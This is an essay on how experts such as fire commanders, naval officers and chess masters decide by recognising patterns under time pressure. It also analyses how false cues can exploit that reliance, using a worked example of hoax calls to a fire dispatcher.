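# How experts decide under time pressure, and how their reliance on recognition can be exploited

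## Experts, novices and decisions that cannot wait

People with long experience of a demanding job often know what to do before they can say why. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often never considered them. In the 1980s researchers turned to fire commanders. In 1989 about thirty people who studied firefighters, naval officers, nuclear plant controllers and others met to look for what these groups had in common. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace the field of "naturalistic decision making" to that meeting. In *Decision Making in Action*, the book that came out of the meeting, Orasanu and Connolly (1993) complained that earlier research had focused mostly on the moment of choosing among fixed and known alternatives,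 and had neglected how people work out what they are facing.

The usual explanation for the experts' speed is that they recognize the situation as similar to ones they have met before, and the resemblance brings a response to mind. This works as long as the signs they rely on mean what they usually mean. Researchers have done much less work on whether someone can steer an expert into the wrong response by faking those signs.

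### One fire, two commanders

In the following illustration, the novice is fictional, but the experienced commander is based on a real case, a plastics factory fire from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). That study, done for the US Army, used interviews with fire officers.

Smoke is coming from the front of the factory. The commander has aimed the hoses at its source and sent a crew onto the roof to open a hole that will let out heat and smoke. The crew calls down that the roof feels spongy towards the back. They can stay and finish the hole or come off the roof.

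The novice knows that a crew must leave a roof that is about to collapse, but he can't tell whether this one is. Any roof can feel spongy to someone who has not walked on many. So he tries to work it out. The fire seems to be at the front, well away from the soft part, which is a reason to stay. On the other hand, the hoses have been running for a minute or two and the smoke looks much the same, and he isn't sure whether that matters. By the time he considers the smoke, he has lost track of who is on the roof.

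The experienced commander has been watching the smoke. If the water were reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It hasn't, so the fire must be further inside. When he gets the report that the roof is spongy, he goes up to feel it, because he knows an inexperienced crew can easily be wrong about this. It is spongy, so he orders everyone off and concludes that the fire is larger than he had thought and probably right underneath them.

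The colour of the smoke and the give of the roof are *cues*, observable features that a person uses to judge a situation. Both commanders have these cues, but the novice lacks the *pattern*, a set of cues held together in memory with what they usually mean and what to do about them. Patterns belong to *long-term memory*, the lasting store of knowledge and experience. *Recognition* is the matching of present cues to such a pattern, and it brings an interpretation or an action to mind without any comparison of options. The novice has to rely on *deliberation*, the slower, effortful process of comparing options or working through consequences. Deliberation depends heavily on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one moment, which is why the novice loses count of his crew.

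Experts need no special faculty to do this. Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition, that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". They compare the expert's skill to a small child's ability to tell a dog from a cat, since the child can't list the cues either.

The illustration oversimplifies in two ways. First, the experienced commander also thinks, since he climbs up to check. Klein (1989) reports in *Strategies of Decision Making* that when experienced people stop to deliberate, they deliberate more than novices about what kind of situation they are in, while novices deliberate more about which response to pick. Klein's recognition-primed decision model also allows for *mental simulation*, in which the expert imagines how an action would unfold. Second, novices also recognise situations. In one comparison of fire commanders, which Klein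 describes in his chapter of the Orasanu and Connolly volume, recognition accounted for 58% of the experts' decisions and 46% of the novices'. Those percentages come from 48 and 33 decisions, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

### Who counts as an expert

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* sets a demanding standard for expert knowledge, which must come from experience and training and lead to superior performance that the person can reproduce. Chess ratings come close to measuring this directly because they are based on wins and losses against other rated players. Hardly any other occupation has an equivalent, so field researchers mostly ask colleagues instead. In Kahneman and Klein's description, a fire captain counts as an expert if others in the service say that a given fire would have spread less had he been in charge. Colleagues' judgments separate very good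 practitioners from mediocre ones with equally long experience.

Researchers who study errors of judgment use a harsher test, comparing the professional with a statistical formula that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can do better than every novice and still do worse than the formula, so two research groups may disagree about whether the same clinician has any expertise.

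In these tests, an expert is broadly a person with long, relevant experience and proven skill in a task, and a novice has little of either. But the meaning of a result about "experts" depends on how the researchers chose them. The 26 officers whom Klein and colleagues interviewed had served for 23 years on average, and none for fewer than 12. The researchers say they were interested in how the officers decided. They did not score the officers' results, though they found errors of judgment in some cases. Their study is therefore good evidence of how senior officers say they decide, but weak evidence that they decide well.

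Expertise also tends to be specific to particular tasks. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much less skilled with "soft" data such as indications of fraud. Someone can know a domain thoroughly and still have had very little practice in detecting deception.

### Fast because it can be, fast because it must be

*Time pressure* is a situation in which deciding later makes the outcome worse or the choice impossible. Klein and colleagues distinguish it from how long the person actually takes to decide. An officer may decide in seconds simply because he can, and a decision under great pressure may still take a while.

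The researchers recorded the time taken and the time pressure for 156 decisions. They graded pressure as 1 for a stable incident, 2 for some potential for escalation, 3 for imminent loss of control and 4 for a threat to life. Officers made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and 61% of the decisions fell into the top two grades. But some of the fast decisions were made under low pressure. Excluding one fire that took a week to contain, officers made 117 decisions by matching the scene to a familiar type. Of these, 35 fell into the lower two grades, where the officer perhaps had minutes to spare. Only nine of the 117 took longer than a minute, so officers made at least 26 of the 35 lower-grade decisions within a minute without needing to decide that fast.

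These figures are rough. The officers found it hard to estimate either quantity, and the researchers coded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute and inferred the degree of pressure largely from the timeline of the fire. But other groups show the same thing. Experienced design engineers under no time pressure still handled 60% of their difficult decisions by recognition, according to Klein's chapter in the 1993 volume. In a five-hour planning exercise that Klein observed, an Army brigade staff made 27 decisions, about 20 of them in less than a minute, although the average gap between decisions was about twelve minutes. Klein's point was that the staff had no time to compare every option for every decision. That is surely right, but they also spent far less time on most decisions than the average gap allowed.

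The distinction matters because an expert can use spare time to check. A commander with a minute to spare can go and feel the roof, but one with no time has to act on the crew's report or ignore it. Orasanu and Connolly add that time stress can exhaust people, make them less vigilant and push them towards simpler reasoning. A study of quick decisions made without time pressure may miss all of this, so it can't establish what happens when an expert is short of time.

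People can also hurry for no good reason. Orasanu and Connolly use a business scenario in which a firm called Betamem tries to convince its rival, Alphadrive, that it has very little time to bring out a new product. Alphadrive's chief executive decides that this is probably a bluff. If she had believed it, she would have rushed the launch without a real deadline.

### Three ways of going wrong

An expert who relies on recognition can make a mistake because the situation is unfamiliar, because it looks familiar but isn't, or because someone has made it look familiar.

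The week-long fire at an oil pumping station was unlike anything the local firefighters had experienced, both in its scale and in its problems, and Klein and colleagues say that the firefighters could not be considered experts in it. The officers noticed that the situation was unfamiliar. They called in consultants, and they reached more than half of their decisions by deliberating or by constructing new options. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing when a situation is unfamiliar as one of the signs of real expertise. Experts can fail to notice, and then they apply the nearest pattern to a situation it does not fit.

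A house fire in the same set of interviews looked ordinary, so an officer led his crew inside. He found what seemed to be the seat of the fire at the rear and put water on it, but the water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The seat of the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers think he reacted because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit a pattern he knew well.

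Nobody had arranged the house fire to mislead the commander. Suppose instead that the owner of a burning warehouse tells the commander it holds furniture, when he knows it holds solvents he has no licence to keep. The commander sees what looks like an ordinary fire and sends in a crew. The owner's false statement is *deceptive input*, information that someone has fabricated, altered or withheld so that another person misjudges a situation. Only cases of this kind are exploitation. The house fire shows that recognition can mislead an expert, but even a hundred fires like it would not show that anyone can cause such a mistake on purpose.

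The officer in the house and the commander at the warehouse may feel much the same. Each has cues that fit a pattern and feels that he knows what he is looking at. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell a sound intuition from a faulty one by how it feels, and that confidence often reflects the consistency of the information more than its quality. Experts can, however, detect an anomaly in the situation itself, such as a quiet house that is too hot. Whether they detect a deception therefore depends largely on whether it leaves an anomaly that they have time to notice.

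Not every successful deception exploits recognition. The warehouse owner might give the commander a false inventory, and the commander might study it, weigh his options carefully and send the crew in. He would then have deliberated from false premises. People also tend to believe what others tell them, and *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this tendency holds whatever their mental workload. An expert who falls for a lie may simply have trusted the speaker, as a novice would have. To show that someone has exploited recognition, a study needs some evidence that the false cue worked because it fit a pattern the expert had learned.

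### Two questions and the evidence for each

How far do experts rely on recognition when time is short? And can a deceiver use that reliance against them?

Interviews bear on the first question, but they record what experts remember and believe about their own thinking. Klein and colleagues describe introspection as an indirect measure with its own biases. Klein also concedes that the commanders might have compared options unconsciously, though he thinks this unlikely and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims it. Recordings and simulators show what people did and when, but researchers have to infer what they were thinking. Archives of chess games also provide a measure of the players' skill and known time limits. Experimenters can deliberately shorten the time available and see what suffers, but their tasks are usually less realistic. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural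 Environments*, objects that laboratory studies of decisions have tended to use novices, ample time and low stakes.

However good this evidence gets, it can't settle the second question, because nobody in an ordinary fire chooses the colour of the smoke to mislead the firefighters. Theorists of expert decision making mostly left deception out. In a later chapter of the Orasanu and Connolly volume, Lipshitz reviewed nine models of how people decide in realistic settings and found that none explicitly dealt with purposefully misleading information. More than thirty years later, Allred and colleagues still find two separate literatures. Researchers who study human decision making have scarcely examined false information as a threat, while those who study false information mostly ask people whether statements are true and seldom look at what they do next. Some of them have found that people who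 deliberate more are better at telling false headlines from true ones, which hints that quick judgment is more vulnerable. But those studies tested headlines, which people don't usually have to judge under time pressure.

Direct evidence on exploitation comes from experiments in which someone gives experts false information to act on, and from real incidents of deception. The stakes in real incidents are genuine, but it is hard to establish afterwards what the expert recognised. Experiments in which a familiar cue misleads experts without a deceiver are less direct evidence, because they show a weakness that a deceiver might be able to use. Studies need to expose novices to the same deception to show whether expertise makes a person easier or harder to deceive, since an expert's mistake alone doesn't show whether a beginner would have made it too.

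## How stored patterns produce a fast decision

### What a chess master sees in five seconds

De Groot found no large difference in how chess masters and weaker players thought ahead. The masters considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But after seeing a board of 25 pieces for five seconds or less, his masters and grandmasters could typically put 23 or 24 of them back in the right place from memory.

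In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. The master's score was well above the handful of separate items that working memory can hold. In endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, the figures were about eight, seven and four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

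So the master's memory was better only for boards that made sense to him. He complained that some test positions looked "unreasonable", and he had trouble with positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine further positions from master games, none in mid-exchange, he got 81% of the pieces right, compared with 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner.

Three players is a tiny sample, but *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) lists replications of the basic result in bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball. The finding about random boards has held up less well, since later experiments showed that strong players keep a small advantage even on those boards.

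Chase and Simon concluded that the master sees groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*, where the beginner sees single pieces. If the master has room for about five items and can remember 20 pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance, so the researchers took a longer pause in the memory task as a sign that the player had moved on to another chunk. On their account, working memory (they call it short-term memory) holds only a label for each chunk. The contents stay in long-term memory, where the player can retrieve each piece within a few hundred milliseconds.

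A chunk is a group of pieces that a player remembers together. It becomes a pattern when it also has a meaning and an action attached. In chunking theory, as Gobet sets it out, each familiar chunk is the "if" part of an if-then rule, and recognising it brings a possible move to mind. This would explain why masters say they simply see the right move. It would also explain why mastery takes ten years or more, because under the theory an expert must learn between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

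The matching process depends on whether the features in view are familiar and includes no separate check that they are genuine. This hardly matters in chess, because an opponent can hide a plan but can't make a bishop look like a knight. Chunking theory was developed by studying chess, so it did not have to address false cues, which matter when the theory is applied to smoke or radar.

### Templates and long-term working memory

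Chunking theory places the labels in working memory, so it wrongly predicted that anything else filling working memory would push them out. In 1976 Neil Charness made chess players wait 30 seconds before they rebuilt a position, and gave some of them another task during the wait. According to Gobet, their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did not significantly reduce it.

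In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. The stronger players recalled more pieces than the original theory allowed. With practice, and by linking positions to the names of famous players, one master worked up to nine boards and replaced as many as 160 pieces correctly.

They explained this by proposing that some chunks grow into *templates*, which form around types of position that the player has met many times. A template has a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces, and *slots* for the details that vary from game to game. A slot can hold a piece, a small chunk, or something more abstract such as a plan. Gobet estimates that a player needs about eight seconds to learn a new chunk but only about a second to add a detail to something he already knows. A master who looks at five boards therefore only has to keep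 track of one template per board. He can also use the template to recall the opening that the position probably came from and the moves that usually suit it.

Slots may come with default values, the details usually found there, so a player can grasp a position without inspecting every square. But a default will be wrong if the part he hasn't inspected is unusual. If people read fires or radar screens in the same way, a deceiver would need to fake only enough cues to call up the template, and the expert would fill in the rest from memory. This is an inference from the theory, since Gobet and Simon tested memory, not deception.

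The third theory came out of research on people who trained themselves to remember long strings of digits. They turned groups of digits into something meaningful, such as running times, and linked the groups in an order they could reconstruct. In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts in many fields learn to use long-term memory as an extension of working memory, and called the result *long-term working memory*. Psychologists had previously thought long-term memory was too slow and unreliable for this. In the theory, experts store information with cues that they can reproduce when they need to retrieve it.

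Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise*, describes two cases that show how specific these skills are. Rajan, a memory expert who had practised on digits, learned to remember strings of 26 symbols such as @ and # after eight sessions, but he first had to practise turning the symbols into digits quickly enough. A woman who had never played chess learned to memorise chess positions in 50 hours, but this was no use for playing. Chess players have to store a position in a form that helps them choose a move.

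This theory depends on what the expert stored earlier still being true. Keeping that information through an interruption is usually a strength, because a commander can deal with a radio call and then return to his picture of the fire. But if a false report has entered that picture, it should survive the interruption just as well as a true one.

Both theories include chunks and experts' rapid use of long-term memory, but they explain that rapid use differently. In template theory, the expert fills slots in a structure he already has, while in long-term working memory theory he uses a learned skill of storing and retrieving. Gobet's main objection to the second theory is about time. On one reading, a chess player stores each piece separately on a mental board. With 32 pieces and five seconds, that allows about 160 milliseconds per piece, whereas the other experts in the theory need at least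 a second per item. Masters also need much less than five seconds, since they placed about 70% of the pieces correctly after one second and close to 90% after two. On another reading, the player stores whole groups, which solves the timing problem, but then most of the explanation is that he recognises the groups.

Gobet helped to invent template theory, so he is not neutral. But Delaney, who has published with Ericsson, also says long-term working memory theory's predictions are sometimes underspecified. He reports that long, demanding interruptions do have small but reliable effects on chess players. He thinks psychologists may need both theories, or a new one that replaces them.

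According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang doubt that familiar patterns account for so much of a chess expert's advantage. They argue that part of it comes from strategic knowledge, which applies to boards that don't look alike. If they are right, copying the look of a familiar situation may not always fool an expert, because he may also ask whether it makes strategic sense.

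### From recognising a situation to acting on it

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which he and his colleagues developed from their interviews with fire commanders in the mid-1980s, describes how people get from noticing cues to acting. The most critical claim in Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short statement on his website, is that people can use experience to come up with a plausible option first. Klein had expected the commanders to recall particular past fires that resembled the present one, but they seldom did. They seemed to have merged their cases into a general sense of what was typical.

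In his chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, Klein applies the model to an apartment fire that Orasanu and Connolly describe in the book's first chapter. The commander sees no smoke or flames at the front of a four-storey building. He walks round the side and sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is burning. He judges that this is a vertical-shaft fire that has only just started. In making that judgment, he also recognises which cues matter, what to expect next, what he can hope to achieve, and what to do.

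An expert who has recognised a situation knows which cues to watch, such as how far a fire has climbed, and doesn't have to look everywhere. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* (McCormack, Wiggins and colleagues, 2014) reports something similar. The study used eye-trackers on six senior intensive care doctors, classed as experts by rank, and twelve trainees as they assessed a mannequin of a baby with breathing trouble. In the first 90 seconds, the experts looked at the mannequin's head and face for about 11 seconds, compared with three for the trainees. The trainees looked at the nurse who was briefing them for about eight seconds, and the experts for less than half a second. The sample was small, the eye-tracker failed for four of the doctors, and the experts may have listened to the nurse without looking. But if experts do narrow their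 attention like this, they are trusting that they have picked the informative cues and that nothing they have stopped watching would change their minds.

The commander expects his crews to be able to get above the fire before it climbs past them. He can use this *expectancy* to test his judgment, as long as he would see events turn out differently if he were wrong.

The firefighter aims to put the fire out because he seems to have time. This judgment depends on the cues showing how much time he has. A clear view of a small fire is a poor guide to that if there is a bigger one he can't see.

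The typical action is to send hoses to the first and second floors. This has worked in past fires, but in all of those fires the same cues had their usual cause. If the cues have a different cause this time, the action may be useless or harmful.

The crews reported that they were too late because the fire had just got past the second floor. The commander went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. To explain it, he imagined that the fire had reached the fourth floor and was pushing smoke along the corridor. This changed all four parts of his judgment. The goal was now rescue, the front stairway mattered because people could leave by it, he expected the fire might outrun the evacuation, and he called for more help and ordered a search. Everyone got out, though the building was gutted.

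When there is time, the expert checks an action by mental simulation before taking it. In Klein's example of a forest fire, the staff planned to move crews to and from the fire line along a certain road. One of them pointed out that a slight change in the wind could bring the fire across it, so they chose a less convenient road. They imagined using the first road, saw what could go wrong and went on to the next, rather than listing the strengths and weaknesses of each.

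A simulation can end in three ways. If the expert foresees no serious trouble, he carries out the action. If he sees a flaw that he can fix, he repairs the plan, as the staff might have done if a lookout had been enough to make the road safe. If he can't fix it, he rejects the action and considers the next most typical one. He runs the simulation on the situation as he understands it. A commander who believes that a warehouse is full of furniture will imagine his crew entering a furniture fire. If he is wrong about the contents, the plan can still pass, however skilfully he simulates it.

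### Three variants

Not every decision goes through all of these steps. Klein distinguishes three variants in his 1997 report. (His 1993 diagram divides them up a little differently.)

In the simple match, the expert recognises the situation, the usual action comes to mind, and he carries it out. Klein thinks this is probably the most common variant. It also has the fewest safeguards, because any cue that brings the pattern to mind is enough to trigger the action.

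In the second variant, the expert isn't sure what he is facing, perhaps because something violated an expectation or because the situation was unclear from the start. He tries to build a story that explains what he has seen. If there are two plausible readings, he may build a story for each and ask which is more coherent. But a false story can also be coherent, and he may reject the true one because it seems absurd. In one case that Klein discusses, an Israeli general had to decide what to do about an aircraft that seemed about to land and then fled west. He tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do that and couldn't, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and had the plane forced down. It was a Libyan airliner. Klein says that even with hindsight it is hard to name a better way of deciding, and he may be right, but the general treated his failure to imagine an innocent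 explanation as evidence about the pilot.

In the third variant, the expert knows what he is facing but is unsure what to do, so he mentally simulates an action before committing to it, as in the forest road example. This protects him against a bad plan but not against a mistaken view of the situation, unless he happens to notice while imagining the plan that something doesn't fit.

### Why the first workable option is not the best one

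Klein's experts usually check one option against a standard and stop as soon as it meets that standard, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. To choose the best option, they would need several options and a way to compare them. A fire commander has good reason to satisfice, because a fire can grow out of control while he compares plans. He also always has an action ready, whereas someone comparing five options has nothing to act on until he finishes.

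The drawback is that he may never find out that there was a better plan. How much this matters depends on how good first ideas are, which Klein and three colleagues tested with 16 skilled chess players. Each player thought aloud about four difficult positions, and the researchers noted the first move he mentioned, whatever he chose in the end. Panels of grandmasters had already judged the positions and awarded points to only 20 of the 124 legal moves, about one in six. Of the 64 first moves, 41 had earned points, or nearly two thirds. So a skilled player's first idea is far better than a random legal move. But a player who always acted on his first idea would have played a move that earned no points more than a third of the time.

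Klein sees limits to satisficing. When someone has to work out what an enemy will do, he says, it is important to find the worst possibility, and relying on recognition can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception". This is his clearest warning about opponents, and it follows from the rule of stopping at the first option that seems good enough. An intelligence officer who settles on the first plausible reading of the enemy's movements may be settling on the one that the enemy prepared for him. The enemy only has to make that reading plausible enough that the officer stops looking, even if another reading would seem better. Comparing several readings would make this deception harder, but it would not help an officer whose facts were all false.

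### When an expectation fails

In Klein's model, an expert should reconsider what kind of situation he is in when something violates his expectations. The commander at the apartment fire did this when his crews reported that they were too late.

An expectation has to be fairly definite for a commander to use it to catch a mistake in time. The commander at the plastics factory knew how soon the smoke should change colour, so he could tell quickly that he was wrong. If he had only expected the fire to die down eventually, he could have gone on spraying water for a long time. A commander also needs to see the result, or hear of it from someone reliable, while he can still change course. If a fake has the same first effects as the real thing, he will not notice the mistake in time.

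An expert who meets a surprise may drop his view of the situation, or he may find a reason to discount the surprise, as people almost always can. Klein's model gives little guidance on which he should do. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) complain that accounts based on pattern recognition explain little about how people handle conflicting evidence or decide when to stop thinking and act. Their Recognition/Metacognition model starts with recognition and adds a second process that examines its results. They based it on interviews with naval officers, concentrating on nine incidents in which the officers had to decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft or vessel.

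In one incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya, an aircraft appeared on radar at close range and headed for an American ship at the speed of a military plane. It did not answer a radio warning, and after two miles it began to circle. The officer in charge of tactical decisions suspected a Libyan attack, but an attacker was unlikely to circle in plain view, and this plane was not using its radar. His best explanation was that the radar had broken. His captain considered another story, in which the plane was friendly, its radio had failed, and it was trying to fly the triangle that returning American aircraft used as a signal. The plane's path did not look much like a triangle, so the captain had to assume that the pilot was flying it very badly. He still found this easier to believe than an attacker circling with a broken radar. He correctly decided that the plane was probably friendly, but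 kept watching it and got his weapons ready in case he was wrong.

Cohen and colleagues divide this kind of thinking into four processes. The officer must first know which evidence supports which conclusion. He then *critiques* the argument, looking for gaps, conflicts and unreliable assumptions. The argument has a gap if the evidence doesn't bear on the question, for example if a plane's speed shows that it is military but not what it intends. It has a conflict if the plane's course suggests an attack but its slow speed suggests a routine patrol. An assumption is unreliable if the conclusion no longer holds once he examines the assumption. For example, he may think a plane is hostile because it turned towards the ship, then realise that it is too far away to have detected the ship.

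When he finds a fault, he tries to *correct* it. He can collect more information, search his memory by turning his attention to something else, or change an assumption and see what follows. The fourth process, the *quick test*, controls the others. He should go on thinking only if the delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful. Otherwise he should act on the best picture he has.

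The model therefore gives the expert a reason to look for problems before an expectation fails. But critiquing depends on a false picture having a visible fault. If a deceiver supplies complete and consistent cues, the officer can detect the deception only by questioning an assumption that seems sound. More information helps only if it comes from a source the deceiver doesn't control. The quick test also depends on cues. A situation that looks entirely routine fails the third condition, so a good enough imitation of routine can prevent any checking.

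Cohen and colleagues also found that experienced officers try to fit awkward evidence into their story before they abandon the story. The researchers defend this, reasonably, by pointing out that the truth seldom fits a pattern perfectly. They compare each explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. But they can't provide a rule for how far it should stretch, and a deceiver whose work has flaws would benefit from an expert who is good at explaining them away.

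Less experienced officers often concentrated on an aircraft's speed, altitude, range and heading. Experienced officers also asked why this country would attack now, why it would choose this ship and this type of plane, and how the plane could have found its target. To fool them, a decoy would have to copy the course and speed of an attack and also fit plausible answers to those questions. This is some reason to think that expertise can protect people from deception, but the evidence comes from what officers recalled in interviews, and most of the incidents were ambiguous rather than staged.

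### What should happen when time is cut

According to chunking theory and template theory, recognition takes a second or two at most. A master given ten seconds for a move instead of three minutes should therefore lose most of his chance to look ahead but hardly any of his ability to recognise the position. A beginner, who has little to rely on besides looking ahead, should suffer more. The psychologist Dennis Holding, whose rival theory Gobet also reviews, thought that masters win largely because they search further, search better and judge the results more accurately, and that they don't need chunks to do so. If Holding was right, cutting the time should remove much of the master's advantage.

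Tests of thinking time can't cleanly separate the two views. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that templates may also help players look ahead, for instance by letting them store what they find more quickly. Template theory is therefore consistent with a master playing worse when he has less time. The results would count against it only if his play suffered as much as a weaker player's, or more.

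According to long-term working memory theory, an expert who has taken in a situation should be able to handle an interruption and pick up where he left off, while a novice loses track. But the expert first needs enough time to take the situation in.

In Klein's model, an expert who runs short of time takes the first action that comes to mind without mentally simulating it. He should do nearly as well as he would with more time if that action is sound, and noticeably worse if it needed repair or should have been rejected. Klein thinks comparing options suits novices, but only if they have plenty of time, and even then they are likely to make mistakes. A hurried novice can't finish the comparison and has no reliable first idea to use instead.

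Cohen and colleagues expect both experienced and inexperienced officers to stop thinking critically when delay becomes too dangerous, but experienced officers are better at working out how much time they have. A less experienced officer tends to stop thinking and prepare to shoot as soon as his ship is within the official range of the enemy's weapons. An experienced one asks at what range this enemy has actually fired in the past, whether the night is too dark for it to fire, and what the plane would have to do before it could launch a weapon. He may find that he has more time than the official range suggests.

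All of these predictions apply to cues that mean what they usually mean. An expert recognizes a pattern just as quickly when the cue is false, and time pressure removes the simulation, the second look and the extra questions that might have exposed it. A hurried expert should therefore be easier to deceive than the same expert with time to spare. It is less clear whether he is easier to deceive than a hurried novice. The novice may not react to a false cue because he may not know the pattern it imitates. But he also has fewer expectations that a fake could violate, so he may believe what he sees.

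## Why a reliable cue can fail against a deceiver

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Klein has spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions work, and Kahneman spent much of his studying intuitions that fail, but when they compared their views, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

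The first condition depends on *cue validity*, which is how reliably a cue indicates what people take it to indicate. A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs, and so does a baby with a serious infection. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect these infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers eventually identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A stock trader has no such cues to learn, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

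Experts can learn the wrong lesson from feedback even when the environment is regular. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

A deceiver breaks the first condition, that cues be valid, in the cases he interferes with. The cue was valid when the expert learned it and may still be valid almost everywhere else, but it is worthless where someone has faked it. The expert has no reason to become less confident as long as the information is consistent. Kahneman and Klein add that evidence that is both redundant and flimsy tends to make people too confident. Someone who controls several cues can produce such evidence by making them agree.

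A deceiver can also distort the feedback an expert learns from. An auditor who approves fraudulent accounts may hear nothing more about them for years and take the silence as a sign that he was right.

Kahneman and Klein think intuition can still work in some contests. They count poker and warfare as high-validity environments, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success even though any one of them may fail. Bluffing is part of poker, so an experienced player has learned his cues from games that included bluffs. But he sees the cards if he calls a bluff and usually doesn't if he folds, so he learns mostly from the bluffs he already suspected. The presence of deceivers therefore matters less than whether the expert met their deceptions while he was learning and found out about them afterwards.

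### A smoke alarm on the line

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage a fake cue can do. A fire dispatcher takes 1,000 calls, of which 200 are true emergencies. She hears a smoke alarm in the background in 90% of the emergencies and in 10% of the other calls, where the cause is usually burnt toast. She therefore hears an alarm in 180 emergencies and 80 other calls, so when she hears one, the chance of a true emergency is 180 out of 260, or 69%.

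Now suppose that hoaxers make 30% of the 720 calls in which there is neither an emergency nor an alarm, and that they start playing a recording of an alarm. This adds 216 false alarms. The dispatcher now hears an alarm in 476 calls, of which 180 are still emergencies, so the chance falls to 38%. If hoaxers make only 1% of those 720 calls, they add about seven false alarms and the chance is 67%. In general, if hoaxers play the recording in a fraction *f* of those calls, the chance of an emergency when she hears an alarm is

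180 / (260 + 720*f*).

An alarm still accompanies 90% of real emergencies, so a dispatcher who thinks back over the fires she has handled will find the cue as reliable as ever. She can learn about the change only from crews who come back having found nothing. In the 30% case, the share of wasted trips doubles from 31% to 62%, which the fire station would soon notice. In the 1% case, it rises from 31% to 33%, which could easily be chance. So where feedback is good, a deceiver is likely to be caught if he fakes a cue often, but may never be noticed if he does it rarely.

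In the 1% case the dispatcher should go on trusting the alarm, since ignoring it would mean ignoring 180 emergencies to avoid seven hoaxes. Even at 38% she should send a crew as long as a missed emergency is at least 1.7 times as bad as a wasted trip, and it is surely far worse than that. But although sending a crew to every alarm is a good policy on average, it lets every hoax succeed. The average may also understate the harm, because a hoaxer can choose his moment, for instance by emptying the station just before he starts a fire across town.

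She can do better with a second cue that the hoaxers can't fake. Suppose the buildings have heat sensors, which show heat in 80% of emergencies and in 10% of other calls. Suppose the two cues are also independent within each kind of call, so an alarm doesn't change the chance that the sensor shows heat. The table gives the chance of a true emergency when she hears an alarm.

| Share of the 720 calls with a faked alarm | Before she checks the sensor | Sensor shows heat | Sensor shows no heat |
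|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 95% | 33% |
| 1% | 67% | 94% | 31% |
| 30% | 38% | 83% | 12% |

In the 30% case, the sensor separates calls that are probably real (83%) from calls that probably aren't (12%). But if she sent nobody to the second group, 36 of the 180 emergencies would get no help. She might do better to send one engine to each of those calls instead of three.

A missing second cue is also poor evidence that someone is lying. In the 1% case she gets about 114 calls with an alarm and no heat, and only six or seven of them are hoaxes. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* makes a similar point about machines meant to spot people with malicious intent. When such people are rare, evaluations that ignore this make the machines look more accurate than they are.

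All of this depends on the second cue being independent and impossible to fake. If burnt toast both sets off the alarm and warms the sensor, the sensor adds less than the table suggests. Some cues are hard to fake for physical reasons. A rugby player who side-steps an opponent can turn his shoulders the wrong way, but his centre of mass has to move in the direction he actually takes. In *Detecting Deception in Movement*, defenders classed as experts moved more in time with the attacker's centre of mass, while novices relied more on his upper body.

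### What deceivers do to cues

The hoaxers imitate a pattern the dispatcher has learned to act on. The imitation may work even where the real pattern would be unlikely. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a security weakness on a server where that weakness was extremely unlikely, and found that expert "red teamers", who attack computer systems to test them, tended to neglect how unlikely it was.

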